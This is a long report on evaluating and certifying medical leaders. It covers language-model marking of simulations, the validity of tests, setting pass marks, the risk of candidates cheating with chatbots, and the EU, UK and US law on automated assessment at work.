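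There seems to be no published evidence on how well these scores predict the performance of medical leaders. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a study of a related task in psychotherapy, in which Li and colleagues used language models to rate the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 online text sessions. Ratings from the best version, GPT-4 with detailed guidelines, correlated at about 0.50 with those of human experts. Agreement was much worse without the guidelines, so an employer should ask what instructions the model was given as well as which model was used.

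A better standard would be how well people do the job. *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes setting aside some interviews with employees, having a language model score them on the competencies that are supposed to matter, and comparing the scores with those employees' performance. This would be fairly inexpensive, but it requires a sound measure of performance, which is the hardest part to obtain for medical leaders.

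Personality questionnaires are an older method, and hospitals have used them on doctors. In *Leadership potential of physicians in a public teaching hospital*, Fioranelli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) invited 40 surgeons and surgical trainees in São Paulo to complete the Caliper Profile, a commercial questionnaire about behaviour at work. Nineteen did so, and the researchers reported high leadership potential in about a quarter of them. They did not compare the results with any measure of how these doctors led, so the study cannot show whether a high rating reflects leadership ability. Only six of the nineteen were trainees, so one trainee's answers could change a percentage for that group by 17 points.

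Evidence on whether personality predicts performance is mixed for managers in general. Weidmann and colleagues cite earlier research that found positive associations, but in their own laboratory, none of the standard personality traits clearly predicted success among managers chosen at random. Among managers chosen because they most wanted the role, those who were more extraverted or rated their own political skill highly did worse. Appointment panels also meet people who want the job, and may well be impressed by extraversion and by candidates' confidence in their political skill.

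### Marking simulations and reading colleagues' comments

Language models can also mark what someone does in a simulation. The closest recent study of doctors in training is *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 92 medical students in Beijing took a history from a simulated patient by voice. For every student, the language model DeepSeek-V3 and a member of the teaching staff each gave a mark out of 100, half for gathering information and half for communication.

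The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if both markers give every student the same mark. The correlation was 0.51 overall, 0.54 for gathering information, which the markers judged with a checklist of about 40 items, and 0.29 for communication. A simulated board meeting or a talk with an angry surgeon would depend mostly on communication, so the communication figure is probably a better guide to how well a model would mark medical leaders.

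For about 95% of students, the teacher's mark would be between 5 points below and 7.5 points above the model's. Half of the students had teachers' marks between 91 and 95, so switching between the teacher and the model could easily move a student from the middle of the class to near the bottom.

The teachers' marks were also an imperfect standard, because some teachers were much stricter than others. For communication, differences between teachers explained about half of the variation that remained after accounting for the model's mark and the case. The narrow range of marks also made agreement look worse. The researchers estimated that overall agreement would have been about 0.72 if students' abilities had varied more. Even so, they advise against using the system alone for high-stakes decisions and recommend it for practice and feedback.

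Software can also analyse what colleagues write about someone. These comments are closer to a medical leader's daily work because they describe real behaviour over months. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* (Verghese, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 102 studies of AI in specialist training, several of which analysed written comments on trainees.

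In one study, Abbott and colleagues (2021) used comments on 24 trainee surgeons to estimate the ratings that a competency committee had given them. They reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83, which means that the software correctly orders two trainees, picked at random from different rating groups, 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictors other than the comments did just as well (0.84), and using both raised the AUC only to 0.87. Competency committees usually see written feedback before they rate anyone, so the software and the committee may agree partly because they used the same comments.

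Booth and colleagues (2023) used software to sort comments on trainee anaesthetists by the skill they described. It did fairly well for professionalism and communication, with an AUC of 0.79 for each. It did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.59, for systems-based practice, which covers how a doctor works within the wider health service and includes most of a medical leader's work.

Anonymous comments about a chief executive also differ from a supervisor's notes on a trainee. There may be only eight comments, and the people who wrote them depend on the chief executive for their jobs. They may leave out complaints for fear of the consequences, and software cannot recover what they left out.

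Video may eventually help to test leadership skill. Roger Daglius Dias of Harvard Medical School described a study of 30 heart operations in which certain patterns of movement in the operating theatre were associated with better teamwork and other non-technical skills, according to *AI May Enhance Clinical Skills, Competence* (2026), a conference report from ABMS, the umbrella organisation for American specialty boards. The study scored whole teams, so it cannot show what any one person contributed. Dias also said that many existing assessments are difficult to validate, especially at higher levels of skill.

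### When the candidate can ask a language model

A simpler problem with a test taken at home is that the answers may not be the candidate's own. In *ChatGPT and the Clinical Informatics Board Examination*, Kumah-Crystal, Mankowitz and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 3.5 practice questions for the American exam in clinical informatics, the specialty of doctors who work on health information systems. It got 190 of 254 right (75%), including 52 of the 68 on leadership and professionalism. The researchers considered the overall score a pass and warned that at-home exams could lose their credibility. ChatGPT 3.5 is now obsolete, and its successors are much better.

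Judgement questions offer little protection. Daniel Sokol, a medical ethicist and barrister, developed an honesty test for doctors with 22 scenarios about telling the truth. Candidates choose the best and worst response to each, and score a point for each choice that matches the answer of a panel of six professors of medical ethics. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, Sokol reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43 out of 44 when he gave it the test in May 2025. The median was 41 for 139 medical students who took the test under supervision, and 40 for 19 advisers and paralegals at an organisation that defends doctors.

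Suppose two candidates for medical director take this test at home. One works alone and scores 41, while the other cheats by pasting each scenario into a chatbot and scores 43, so the candidate who cheated is rated as more honest.

If every candidate cheats, nearly all of them will score 42 or 43, and the remaining differences will mostly reflect which model they used. Earlier evidence of validity no longer applies, because it came from people who answered the questions themselves. Supervision solves this problem, but even a supervised test measures only whether a doctor recognises the honest answer, and he may not act on it.

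Essays and portfolios are at least as exposed. Acheson (2026), in *Student Leadership Development in a Gen‐AI Higher Education Landscape*, describes a "crisis of authenticity" in the assessment of student leaders, because AI can write their reflective essays and complete their self-assessments. The same applies to medical leaders who submit written assignments for a credential. RACMA's assessment is better protected because candidates also present their critique of a business case and answer examiners in person.

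The AI leadership test would need supervision too, because a candidate at home could copy the clues and the chat into a second model, which could suggest the next question and work out the percentages. Supervision would raise the cost of a test used for hiring above the $23 per participant.

An employer could instead give every candidate the same model and let them use it openly. Acheson argues that AI literacy is a leadership competency, and medical leaders at the RACMA conference put it on their list for 2030. But the test would then measure how well candidates work with that model, so the employer should include some cases where its advice is wrong.

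### What a validation study for medical leaders would need

A useful study would start with a single role, because chief medical officers and chief executives do different work and evidence about one may not apply to the other. To study chief medical officers of acute hospitals, for example, researchers should first ask people in the post which decisions and conversations matter most, and check how many of them the test covers. A text chat with three cooperative followers covers some, but it leaves out others, such as telling a famous surgeon to stop operating.

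The researchers also need an outcome that depends on the leader. The hospital's overall results are unsuitable, for the reasons given in the previous section. The researchers could ask the people who report to the leader what she did on particular occasions. They could also take a sample of serious complaints from each hospital and have two independent reviewers judge what the leader knew, when she knew it and how she responded. The reviewers must not know her test score. Comparing the two sets of judgements would let the researchers estimate how reliable they are, and so how highly they could correlate with the test scores.

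A study needs about 85 leaders to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 194 to detect a correlation of 0.2. Even a study of 200 leaders would give an imprecise estimate. If it found a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.42. England has roughly 200 trusts, and few of them appoint a new chief medical officer in any one year, so a study of this size would need several years or several countries. Including clinical directors would make recruitment quicker but would change the role being studied.

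Employers must not see the scores during the study, because if they used them to select people, the study could greatly underestimate how well the test predicts performance. Suppose the test correlates at 0.4 with performance among all applicants. If hospitals appointed only the top tenth on the test, the correlation among those appointed would be about 0.18.

Follow-up should last at least two years, and probably three. A store manager can change prices in a week, but a chief medical officer may need a year to replace a failing head of department. The researchers should collect some results after 12 months, because many leaders will leave before the end. They should also find out why people left and keep dismissed leaders in the analysis, because those are the people they most need to learn about.

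Researchers studying an AI leadership test should also refine and check the model that plays the followers, then leave it unchanged. Gao and colleagues did this with their scoring instructions, which they refined on earlier records, checked on 30 records they had set aside, and did not change again. If the supplier later replaces GPT-4o with a newer model, the simulated followers may volunteer more clues, and the old results may no longer apply.

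Finally, every candidate should have a structured interview, in which trained interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers separately on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview would be too weak a comparison. Showing that a test is better than a structured interview takes far more people than showing that it works at all. If the test correlated at 0.35 with later performance and the interview at 0.25, and the two correlated at 0.3 with each other, a study would need about 950 leaders for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

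A hospital that already interviews well has no reason to buy the test unless the test and interview together predict performance better than the interview alone.

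## Turning a score into a certificate

A hospital that tests its own applicants can keep the scores private, and it bears the consequences of its own mistakes. A certificate, however, is a public claim that people rely on without seeing the score. If a college certifies a doctor as a medical leader, a board in another city may appoint her years later without knowing whether she passed easily or by a single mark. The college has to be able to defend its decisions to that board and to the candidates it failed.

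*Testing in the Professions* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2017) describes credentialing exams as tests of minimal competence. A doctor with a high score will not necessarily do the job better than one who barely passed, so a board should not use exam scores to rank certified applicants.

### Defining the standard

The certifying body first has to find out what the job requires, usually through a job analysis, which means asking people in the post what they do and what they need to know. The main American guide to this work is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. It has been free to read since 2021, according to the *Testing Standards* page of NCME, the measurement specialists' association.

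Cizek, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*, turned the joint standards and three other guides into a checklist for certifying bodies. It includes stating what the scores are for and which uses would be inappropriate. For the AI leadership test in the previous section, a certifying body could honestly state that the certificate holder can draw information out of three cooperative followers and combine it, but it would need far more evidence to state that the holder can run a hospital.

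A leadership questionnaire can perform respectably in testing and still be far from good enough to certify leaders. In *Development and preliminary validation of a leadership competency instrument*, Ang, Koh and colleagues (2016) tested one on 106 physiotherapists, pharmacists and other allied health professionals at Singapore General Hospital, whose department heads had chosen them as existing or promising leaders. Participants rated themselves on 25 qualities, from courage to budget management, and then agreed a score with their supervisors. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.58 with their scores on an established leadership questionnaire. When two people held different grades, the more senior one had the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the established questionnaire.

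However, the supervisors presumably knew everyone's grade, which may have influenced the scores they agreed on. The researchers left it to later studies to test whether the scores predict how well people lead. A voluntary certificate that relied on self-ratings could also attract overconfident people and then pass them. Weidmann and colleagues found that overconfident volunteers were more willing to lead both human teams (a correlation of 0.27) and AI teams (0.29).

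Evidence that a course works is not enough either. *Measuring Leadership Growth* (Hertling and Smith-Jentsch, 2026) reports significant growth in trust-building, communication and teamwork among physicians in leadership programmes, but a group can improve on average while some members remain below any reasonable standard.

### Setting the pass mark

In psychologist William Angoff's method, a panel of people who know the job imagine a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, each panellist estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a panellist's estimates is the score she expects from the candidate, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the pass mark.

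For a five-question test, a panellist might estimate 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5. If two colleagues' estimates add up to 3.1 and 3.9, the pass mark is 3.5 out of 5.

Panellists disagree, so the pass mark has a margin of error. If ten panellists' totals for a 100-question exam have a standard deviation of 5 marks, the standard error of their average is 5 ÷ √10, or about 1.6 marks. A second, equally qualified panel could easily set the pass mark one or two marks higher.

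A simulated board meeting has no separate questions to estimate. For complex tasks like this, Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's book describes the Body of Work method, in which judges decide whether each of a range of whole performances deserves to pass. The pass mark is the score at which their verdicts change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes". This method suits leadership simulations better, but the judges need enough recordings of borderline performances, and few medical leaders take such tests.

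Whichever method the body uses, the pass mark should reflect what the job requires. Cizek and colleagues warn against setting it to control how many people pass. The veterans' star ratings put a fixed share of hospitals in the bottom group, and a certificate awarded to the top half of candidates would have the same fault.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a certificate given to someone who does not meet the standard, and a false failure is a certificate denied to someone who does. How often these errors happen depends on the correlation, *r*, between test scores and real competence.

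There is a simple formula for the case where scores and competence are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they rise together in a straight line) and both the pass mark and the true standard sit at the median. Half of the candidates then pass, and half are competent. The share who both pass and are competent is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π, with the angle in radians. Dividing by the half who pass gives the share of passers who meet the standard:

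1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

| Correlation (*r*) | Passers who meet the standard | False passes per 200 candidates | False failures per 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33 | 33 |
| 0.737 | 76% | 24 | 24 |

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so a test with a correlation of 0.3 is only ten percentage points better than that.

In the leadership experiment, the estimated correlation between a leader's AI score and her true effect on human teams is 0.737. This is √(0.81 × 0.67), assuming both tests have the same reliability of about 0.83. Nobody has shown that this correlation holds beyond the experiment's puzzles, so no college should tell employers that 76% of its certified leaders are competent. For leadership skill alone, the correlation is 0.60, so 70% of those who pass would meet the standard.

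Raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false failures. Suppose half of 200 candidates are competent and the correlation is 0.5. If the college passes the top fifth instead of the top half, it wrongly passes about 9 candidates instead of 33, but wrongly fails about 69 instead of 33.

Most people who apply for a senior credential may well be competent. Suppose 75% of candidates pass, as in the American HALM exam, 75% are competent, and the correlation between scores and competence is 0.5. Then about 83% of those who pass are competent, and so are about 52% of those who fail. The correlation is an assumption, since there seems to be no published estimate of how well HALM scores reflect competence in the job.

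Some candidates' results would also change if they took the test again. If *r* is the test's reliability and the pass mark is at the median, the formula above gives the share of candidates who would get the same result twice. For a reliability of 0.83, the share is 81%, so nearly one candidate in five would get a different result. Most of them would score close to the pass mark, which is why Cizek and colleagues ask certifying bodies to report the measurement error there as well as for the test as a whole.

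Before it sees anyone's score, a college should decide whether it is more willing to fail a competent leader or pass an incompetent one. If the certificate is optional, a candidate who is wrongly failed loses a line on her CV. If hospitals may appoint only certified leaders, a wrong failure can end her career, and a remote hospital may have nobody to appoint. A wrong pass is more serious for staff and patients, who didn't choose to take that risk.

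### Comparing the pass rates of men and women

Adverse impact is a markedly lower pass rate for one group than for another. Suppose 72 of 120 men and 36 of 80 women pass a leadership test. The pass rates are 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75 (45 ÷ 60). As a guideline for hiring tests, US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as a sign of adverse impact.

The next check is whether chance could explain the gap. Of the 200 candidates, 108 (54%) passed. If men and women had the same chance of passing, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates would be √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/120 + 1/80)), or 0.072. The observed difference of 0.15 is about 2.1 times as large (*z* = 2.1), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 4% of the time. The college should investigate, but it cannot yet say whether the cause lies in the test, the marking or the candidates'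 access to senior posts.

If software does the marking, the college can test the marking separately by having examiners mark the same performances. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a review for the testing company ACT, cites a limit of 0.10 standard deviations for the average difference between human and automated scores in any group. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, software would exceed this limit if it scored women, on average, more than 1 point lower than the examiners did. The comparison cannot detect a bias that the examiners and the software share.

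These checks are weak for senior leaders because few of them take any one test. In a year with 12 men and 8 women, 7 men and 4 women might pass, giving a ratio of 0.86, which would raise no concern. If one more woman fails, the ratio drops to 0.64. Neither result can be distinguished from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between pass rates of 60% and 45%, a college would need about 173 men and 173 women. Comparisons between ethnic groups are usually even harder.

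A college with few candidates can combine several years of results if the test has not changed. It can also look for questions that assume a particular kind of career, and have examiners mark transcripts without names or voices. It should not announce that the test is fair just because the difference was "not significant", since with 20 candidates even a very unfair test would often produce that result.

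### Retests and expiry dates

Retests give people who failed through bad luck another chance, but they also make weaker candidates more likely to pass by luck. In RACMA's oral exam, for example, candidates who fail only one of the four stations may take a fifth, and candidates can attempt the whole exam up to four times.

If the stations are independent, a hypothetical strong candidate with a 90% chance of passing each one has only a 66% chance of passing all four (0.9⁴). The fifth station raises her chance of passing the exam to 92%. For a hypothetical weaker candidate with a 50% chance at each station, the fifth raises it from 6% to 19%. If he takes the exam four times without improving, he has a 56% chance of passing eventually. Real candidates usually study between attempts, but a college that allows retests should still require some training first and count eventual passes when it estimates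 its error rate.

Each retest also needs new material, or it will partly measure memory. Two versions are never exactly equal in difficulty, so testing bodies adjust the scores until it doesn't matter which version a candidate takes. This process, called equating, is hard with few candidates and harder with simulations, because each version contains only a few tasks.

People who fail want to know what to study. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's book warns that scores for single topics are unreliable because they rest on few questions. Someone who got two of five finance questions right may spend six months studying finance when she was merely unlucky. Examiners' comments on what she did in a simulation are likely to be more useful.

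An expiry date limits how long employers rely on an old result. As a rule of thumb, the same book recommends that certifying bodies repeat the job analysis every three to seven years, depending on how fast the profession changes. Certificates could reasonably expire on a similar schedule. Suppose the correlation between a score and current competence falls from 0.737 to 0.5 over five years. If the pass mark and the standard are both at the median, the share of holders who meet the standard would fall from 76% to 67%. Holders of the Certified Physician Executive credential keep it by remaining active members of an association, which gives employers no new evidence about their skill.

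### When the model changes

A supplier can change a language model far more often than a college revises its exam. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 points and a pass mark fixed at the median score. If an updated model then marks the same performances 3 points higher on average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 62%, even though the candidates are no better.

If the model only marks performances, the college can check an update with little work by keeping a set of recorded performances with examiners' marks, running the old and new versions on them, and looking closely at results near the pass mark. It should run each version more than once, because a language model can give the same performance different marks.

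A model that plays the followers is harder to check because old recordings can't be used. If the new followers offer more clues, the leader will ask different questions, so the college needs new volunteers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift in the average score, it would need about 175 people with each version. If everyone leads teams with both versions, in random order, and their two scores correlate at 0.8, fewer than 40 people would be enough. Even if the averages are equal, the two versions may rank people differently, and checking that takes a larger group.

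The college has to compare the versions while both are available, so its contract should guarantee notice and a period of overlap. If the versions agree, the college can adjust the scores and continue testing. If they don't, the new version is a new test, and the college should set a new pass mark and look for new evidence of validity. Certificates issued under the old version should normally remain valid until they expire, unless the comparison reveals a fault in that version. The college should then correct the affected results promptly and tell employers who relied on them.

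### What certification bodies may hand to software

The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA), an American body that accredits certification programmes, sets out its rules in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (2025). Software may produce preliminary scores but may not decide on its own whether someone is certified. Experts set the pass mark. Programmes must tell the public what part AI plays in scoring, and they remain accountable for AI that a supplier runs for them.

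NCCA lets programmes audit samples of automated decisions instead of having a person check every score, but a person must lead a review of every adverse decision before it becomes final. This protects candidates from false failures better than it protects hospitals from false passes, because a pass outside the sample may never be reviewed. For medical leaders, a college could also review everyone who passes by a narrow margin.

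A programme must notify NCCA of a "material change", which includes changes to how it develops, administers or evaluates its exams. Under the guidance, the programme itself judges whether its use of AI is a material change. A college would be wise to treat any update that could change a pass into a failure as material.

The joint standards call for documentation of the theory and evidence behind any algorithm that scores complex answers, and for evidence that the scores are valid for relevant groups. Both are difficult to provide when the supplier keeps the algorithm secret. According to NCME, the 2014 edition identified the tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate them. A college should not use a product if it cannot get the information it needs to defend its certificate.

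Wood and colleagues also cite thresholds for agreement between software and examiners. One is a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the quadratic weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Another is that the kappa between the software and an examiner should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two examiners. In the Beijing study of medical students, a closely related measure of agreement was only 0.51 overall and 0.29 for communication.

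Software can agree closely with an examiner without being valid, because it can learn her mistakes along with her skill. One suggestion in the literature that Wood and colleagues review is to have some examiners read slowly and carefully and others quickly. If the software agrees more with the first group, it is more likely to be measuring something that matters.

### Formulas and examiners

The best argument for algorithmic marking is consistency. Suppose an examiner weighs the evidence as a good formula does, but inconsistently, so that her judgements of the same candidates on two occasions correlate at only 0.6. If the formula correlates at 0.5 with competence, her judgements will correlate at about 0.39 (0.5 × √0.6) because of her inconsistency alone. Software is also cheap, and the AI leadership test cost about a fifth as much per person as the human version.

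Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1954. Given the same information, simple formulas have often matched or beaten the experts. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a panel that relies on intuition to recognise a good leader. But most of those comparisons did not involve medical leaders. They also worked because researchers could check both the formulas and the experts against an outcome, and colleges have little such evidence about medical leaders.

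Examiners can deal with cases that the formula's writers did not foresee. For example, a candidate who spent two years closing an unsafe hospital may have terrible results and bitter comments from colleagues. An examiner can ask what she knew, what choices she had and how she treated the staff. The same freedom lets an examiner make excuses for a candidate who reminds him of himself, and a college may never find out.

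For now, the most defensible arrangement is for examiners to judge what a candidate did and for a published rule to combine their marks, as in RACMA's oral exam. The evidence for formulas is strongest for combining information, and the evidence that software can judge a difficult conversation is much weaker. Software could still serve as a second marker, with another examiner called in whenever the two marks differ by more than a set amount. Wood and colleagues' review lists this as one way to combine human and automated scoring when the stakes are high.

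Examiners should be able to depart from the rule in unusual cases, but only with written reasons. The college should check later whether these departures were right. It should also count them for each examiner, because an examiner who makes an exception for every fourth candidate is no longer applying the rule.

Written reasons also help candidates, whatever their legal rights of appeal. A candidate who receives only a score of 54 from the software can dispute very little, but if an examiner writes that she interrupted the nurse twice and never asked about the drug chart, she can watch the recording and dispute those claims.

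## The law on scoring people at work

Suppose a hospital rates its senior leaders with a model trained on staff surveys, staff turnover and complaints. The model flags the medical director for poor leadership, and two weeks later the chief executive removes her from the post. She wants to know whether software played a part, why it flagged her, whether anyone will reconsider the decision, and where she can appeal.

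In late November 2026, the answers depended mainly on where she worked and how closely the chief executive had followed the flag. Several of the laws that would help her most do not take effect until 2027.

### European Union: when software decides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already protects a medical leader from some automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that Article 22 applies only if a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the leader, the law authorises it, or the leader explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the leader can insist that a person intervene, and can also give her side and contest the decision.

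Losing a senior post is clearly significant, so the dispute would be over whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. If the chief executive interviewed her staff and reached his own view, Article 22 does not apply. If he signed a removal letter because of the flag and looked at nothing else, Article 22 probably applies, since European regulators do not count a token gesture as human involvement. The type of software makes no difference, because a fixed formula is automated processing too.

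A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for two organisations to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the credit score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

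The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, which was enough to make the score a decision even if bank staff were involved. Without that ruling, the lender would have had to justify a score it could not explain, and the agency, which could explain it, would have had no duty to the applicant. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out.

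The medical director can also ask how the model reached its result. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the supplier claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against her right to know.

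### A college whose score settles the appointment

If a college's software marks a leadership test without an examiner, and a hospital rejects everyone who fails, the college is in much the same position as SCHUFA. It is probably making an automated decision whenever the software fails one of that hospital's applicants, so it needs one of the three grounds in Article 22.

Consent is a weak ground for automated marking, because an applicant who refuses the test cannot get the job. The college could argue that its contract with the candidate makes automated marking necessary, but this is hard to defend if examiners could do the marking. It is safer for an examiner to decide every failure before it becomes final, as NCCA already requires of the programmes it accredits.

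The court did not say what share of refusals amounts to drawing strongly on a score. If one hospital rejects everyone who fails and another treats the result as a minor point, the same score could be an automated decision only for applicants to the first hospital. The college should therefore ask hospitals how they use its results, because a contract term against relying on the score alone will not help much if hospitals ignore it.

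RACMA's oral exam would probably fall outside the ruling despite its fixed pass rule, because the scores come from human examiners.

EU candidates also have rights over exams marked by people. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, brought a case after failing an exam, and in 2017 the CJEU held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A doctor who fails an exam can normally ask to see both, but she cannot use data protection law to correct a wrong answer.

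### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will add to these rights. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating people at work. The hospital's leadership model fits this description. A formula that people wrote by hand probably does not count as AI under the act, so a league table like NHS England's would fall outside it.

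A college's marking software could fall under a separate high-risk category for education and vocational training, but it is unclear whether that category covers a body that certifies people without teaching them. If the college offers the test to hospitals for choosing leaders, the employment category should apply. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

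The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- give the job of oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using it

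A hospital can also unintentionally become the provider, with the provider's duties, if it buys software meant for coaching and uses it to decide whom to remove.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

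Article 86 of the act entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so a hospital could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. For now, the medical director would do better to rely on the GDPR.

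Some parts of the act do apply. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), employers must help staff learn about the AI they use. Since February 2025, the act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital that buys interview software should check that the software does not do this. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This should make it easier to check whether a leadership model marks down one ethnic group.

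### United Kingdom: fewer limits, similar safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decision-making. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

A hospital no longer needs one of the three special grounds to let software make most kinds of significant decision. But if no person had a meaningful part in such a decision about its medical director, the hospital must tell her about it, let her put her case, have a person intervene if she asks, and let her contest the result.

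The stricter rule still applies when a decision is based even partly on special category data, which includes data about health, ethnicity and trade union membership. Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025* identifies this as the main remaining limit for employers. If the leadership model counts sick leave, it is probably using health data. The hospital would then need the leader's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal need together with a substantial public interest. To tell which rule it has to follow, the hospital must know what data goes into its model.

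UK courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that organisations have had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June.

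Ordinary employment law may help her more. If the hospital dismisses her and she has two years' service (reduced to six months' service from January 2027), it must have a fair reason and follow a fair procedure. Under the Acas code on discipline and poor performance, a fair procedure normally means telling her the problem, holding a meeting and offering an appeal. A hospital whose only explanation was that the model had flagged her would struggle to defend the dismissal at an employment tribunal.

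### Fitness and barring in the NHS

Directors in England must also meet the fit and proper person test in Regulation 5 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014. They must be of good character, have the necessary competence, skills and experience, and be healthy enough to do the job. Anyone who has taken part in serious misconduct or mismanagement in running a health or care service fails the test.

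The trust decides whether she passes, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, can act against a trust that keeps an unfit director. A poor score from a model might prompt the trust to look into her competence, but it is weak evidence that she is incompetent, because little is known about how valid such scores are. The regulation gives her no separate right of appeal. Trusts also complete a standard reference when a board member leaves, so an unchecked flag could affect her next application.

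The planned barring scheme would be far more serious for her. Its grounds include serious misconduct and silencing whistleblowers, according to a minister's statement of July 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Regulation of NHS Managers* (2025). Poor leadership is neither, so a low score alone should not get anyone barred.

The scheme will not cover managers at NHS England, which the government is abolishing, according to Managers in Partnership's *Professional regulation*. The union also says that absence from the list will be evidence of fitness to practise, though this evidence would be weak. The government expected to legislate during this parliament, according to the union's *Government unveils barring scheme for executive level managers*, so the details of notice and appeal are still to come.

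### United States: discrimination law and the supplier

Most American employees work at will, so a hospital can usually remove a medical director without giving a reason unless her contract or a statute prevents it. Hospital bylaws often give doctors a hearing before they lose the right to treat patients there, but that protection doesn't necessarily cover the loss of a management post. No general federal law entitles a medical director to know that a private hospital used software to assess her, or to have a person review the result.

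Federal law prohibits discrimination, including by race, sex, disability and, for people aged 40 or over, age. A leader can bring a claim even if nobody intended to discriminate. For example, if a model gives lower scores to leaders who have been in post for a long time, older leaders would tend to score worse. An older leader could then claim disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

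The government has largely withdrawn from such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Even before the order, the EEOC had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order did not repeal the statutes, so she can still sue.

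The main test case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. He sued Workday as the employers' "agent", and in July 2024 the court let those claims go ahead, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. It found that Mobley had substantially alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The order did not decide whether the system discriminates, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the group.

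Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have agreed, according to HR Dive. That argument would not defeat the medical director's claim, because she already had the job and the Supreme Court accepted such claims from employees in 2005.

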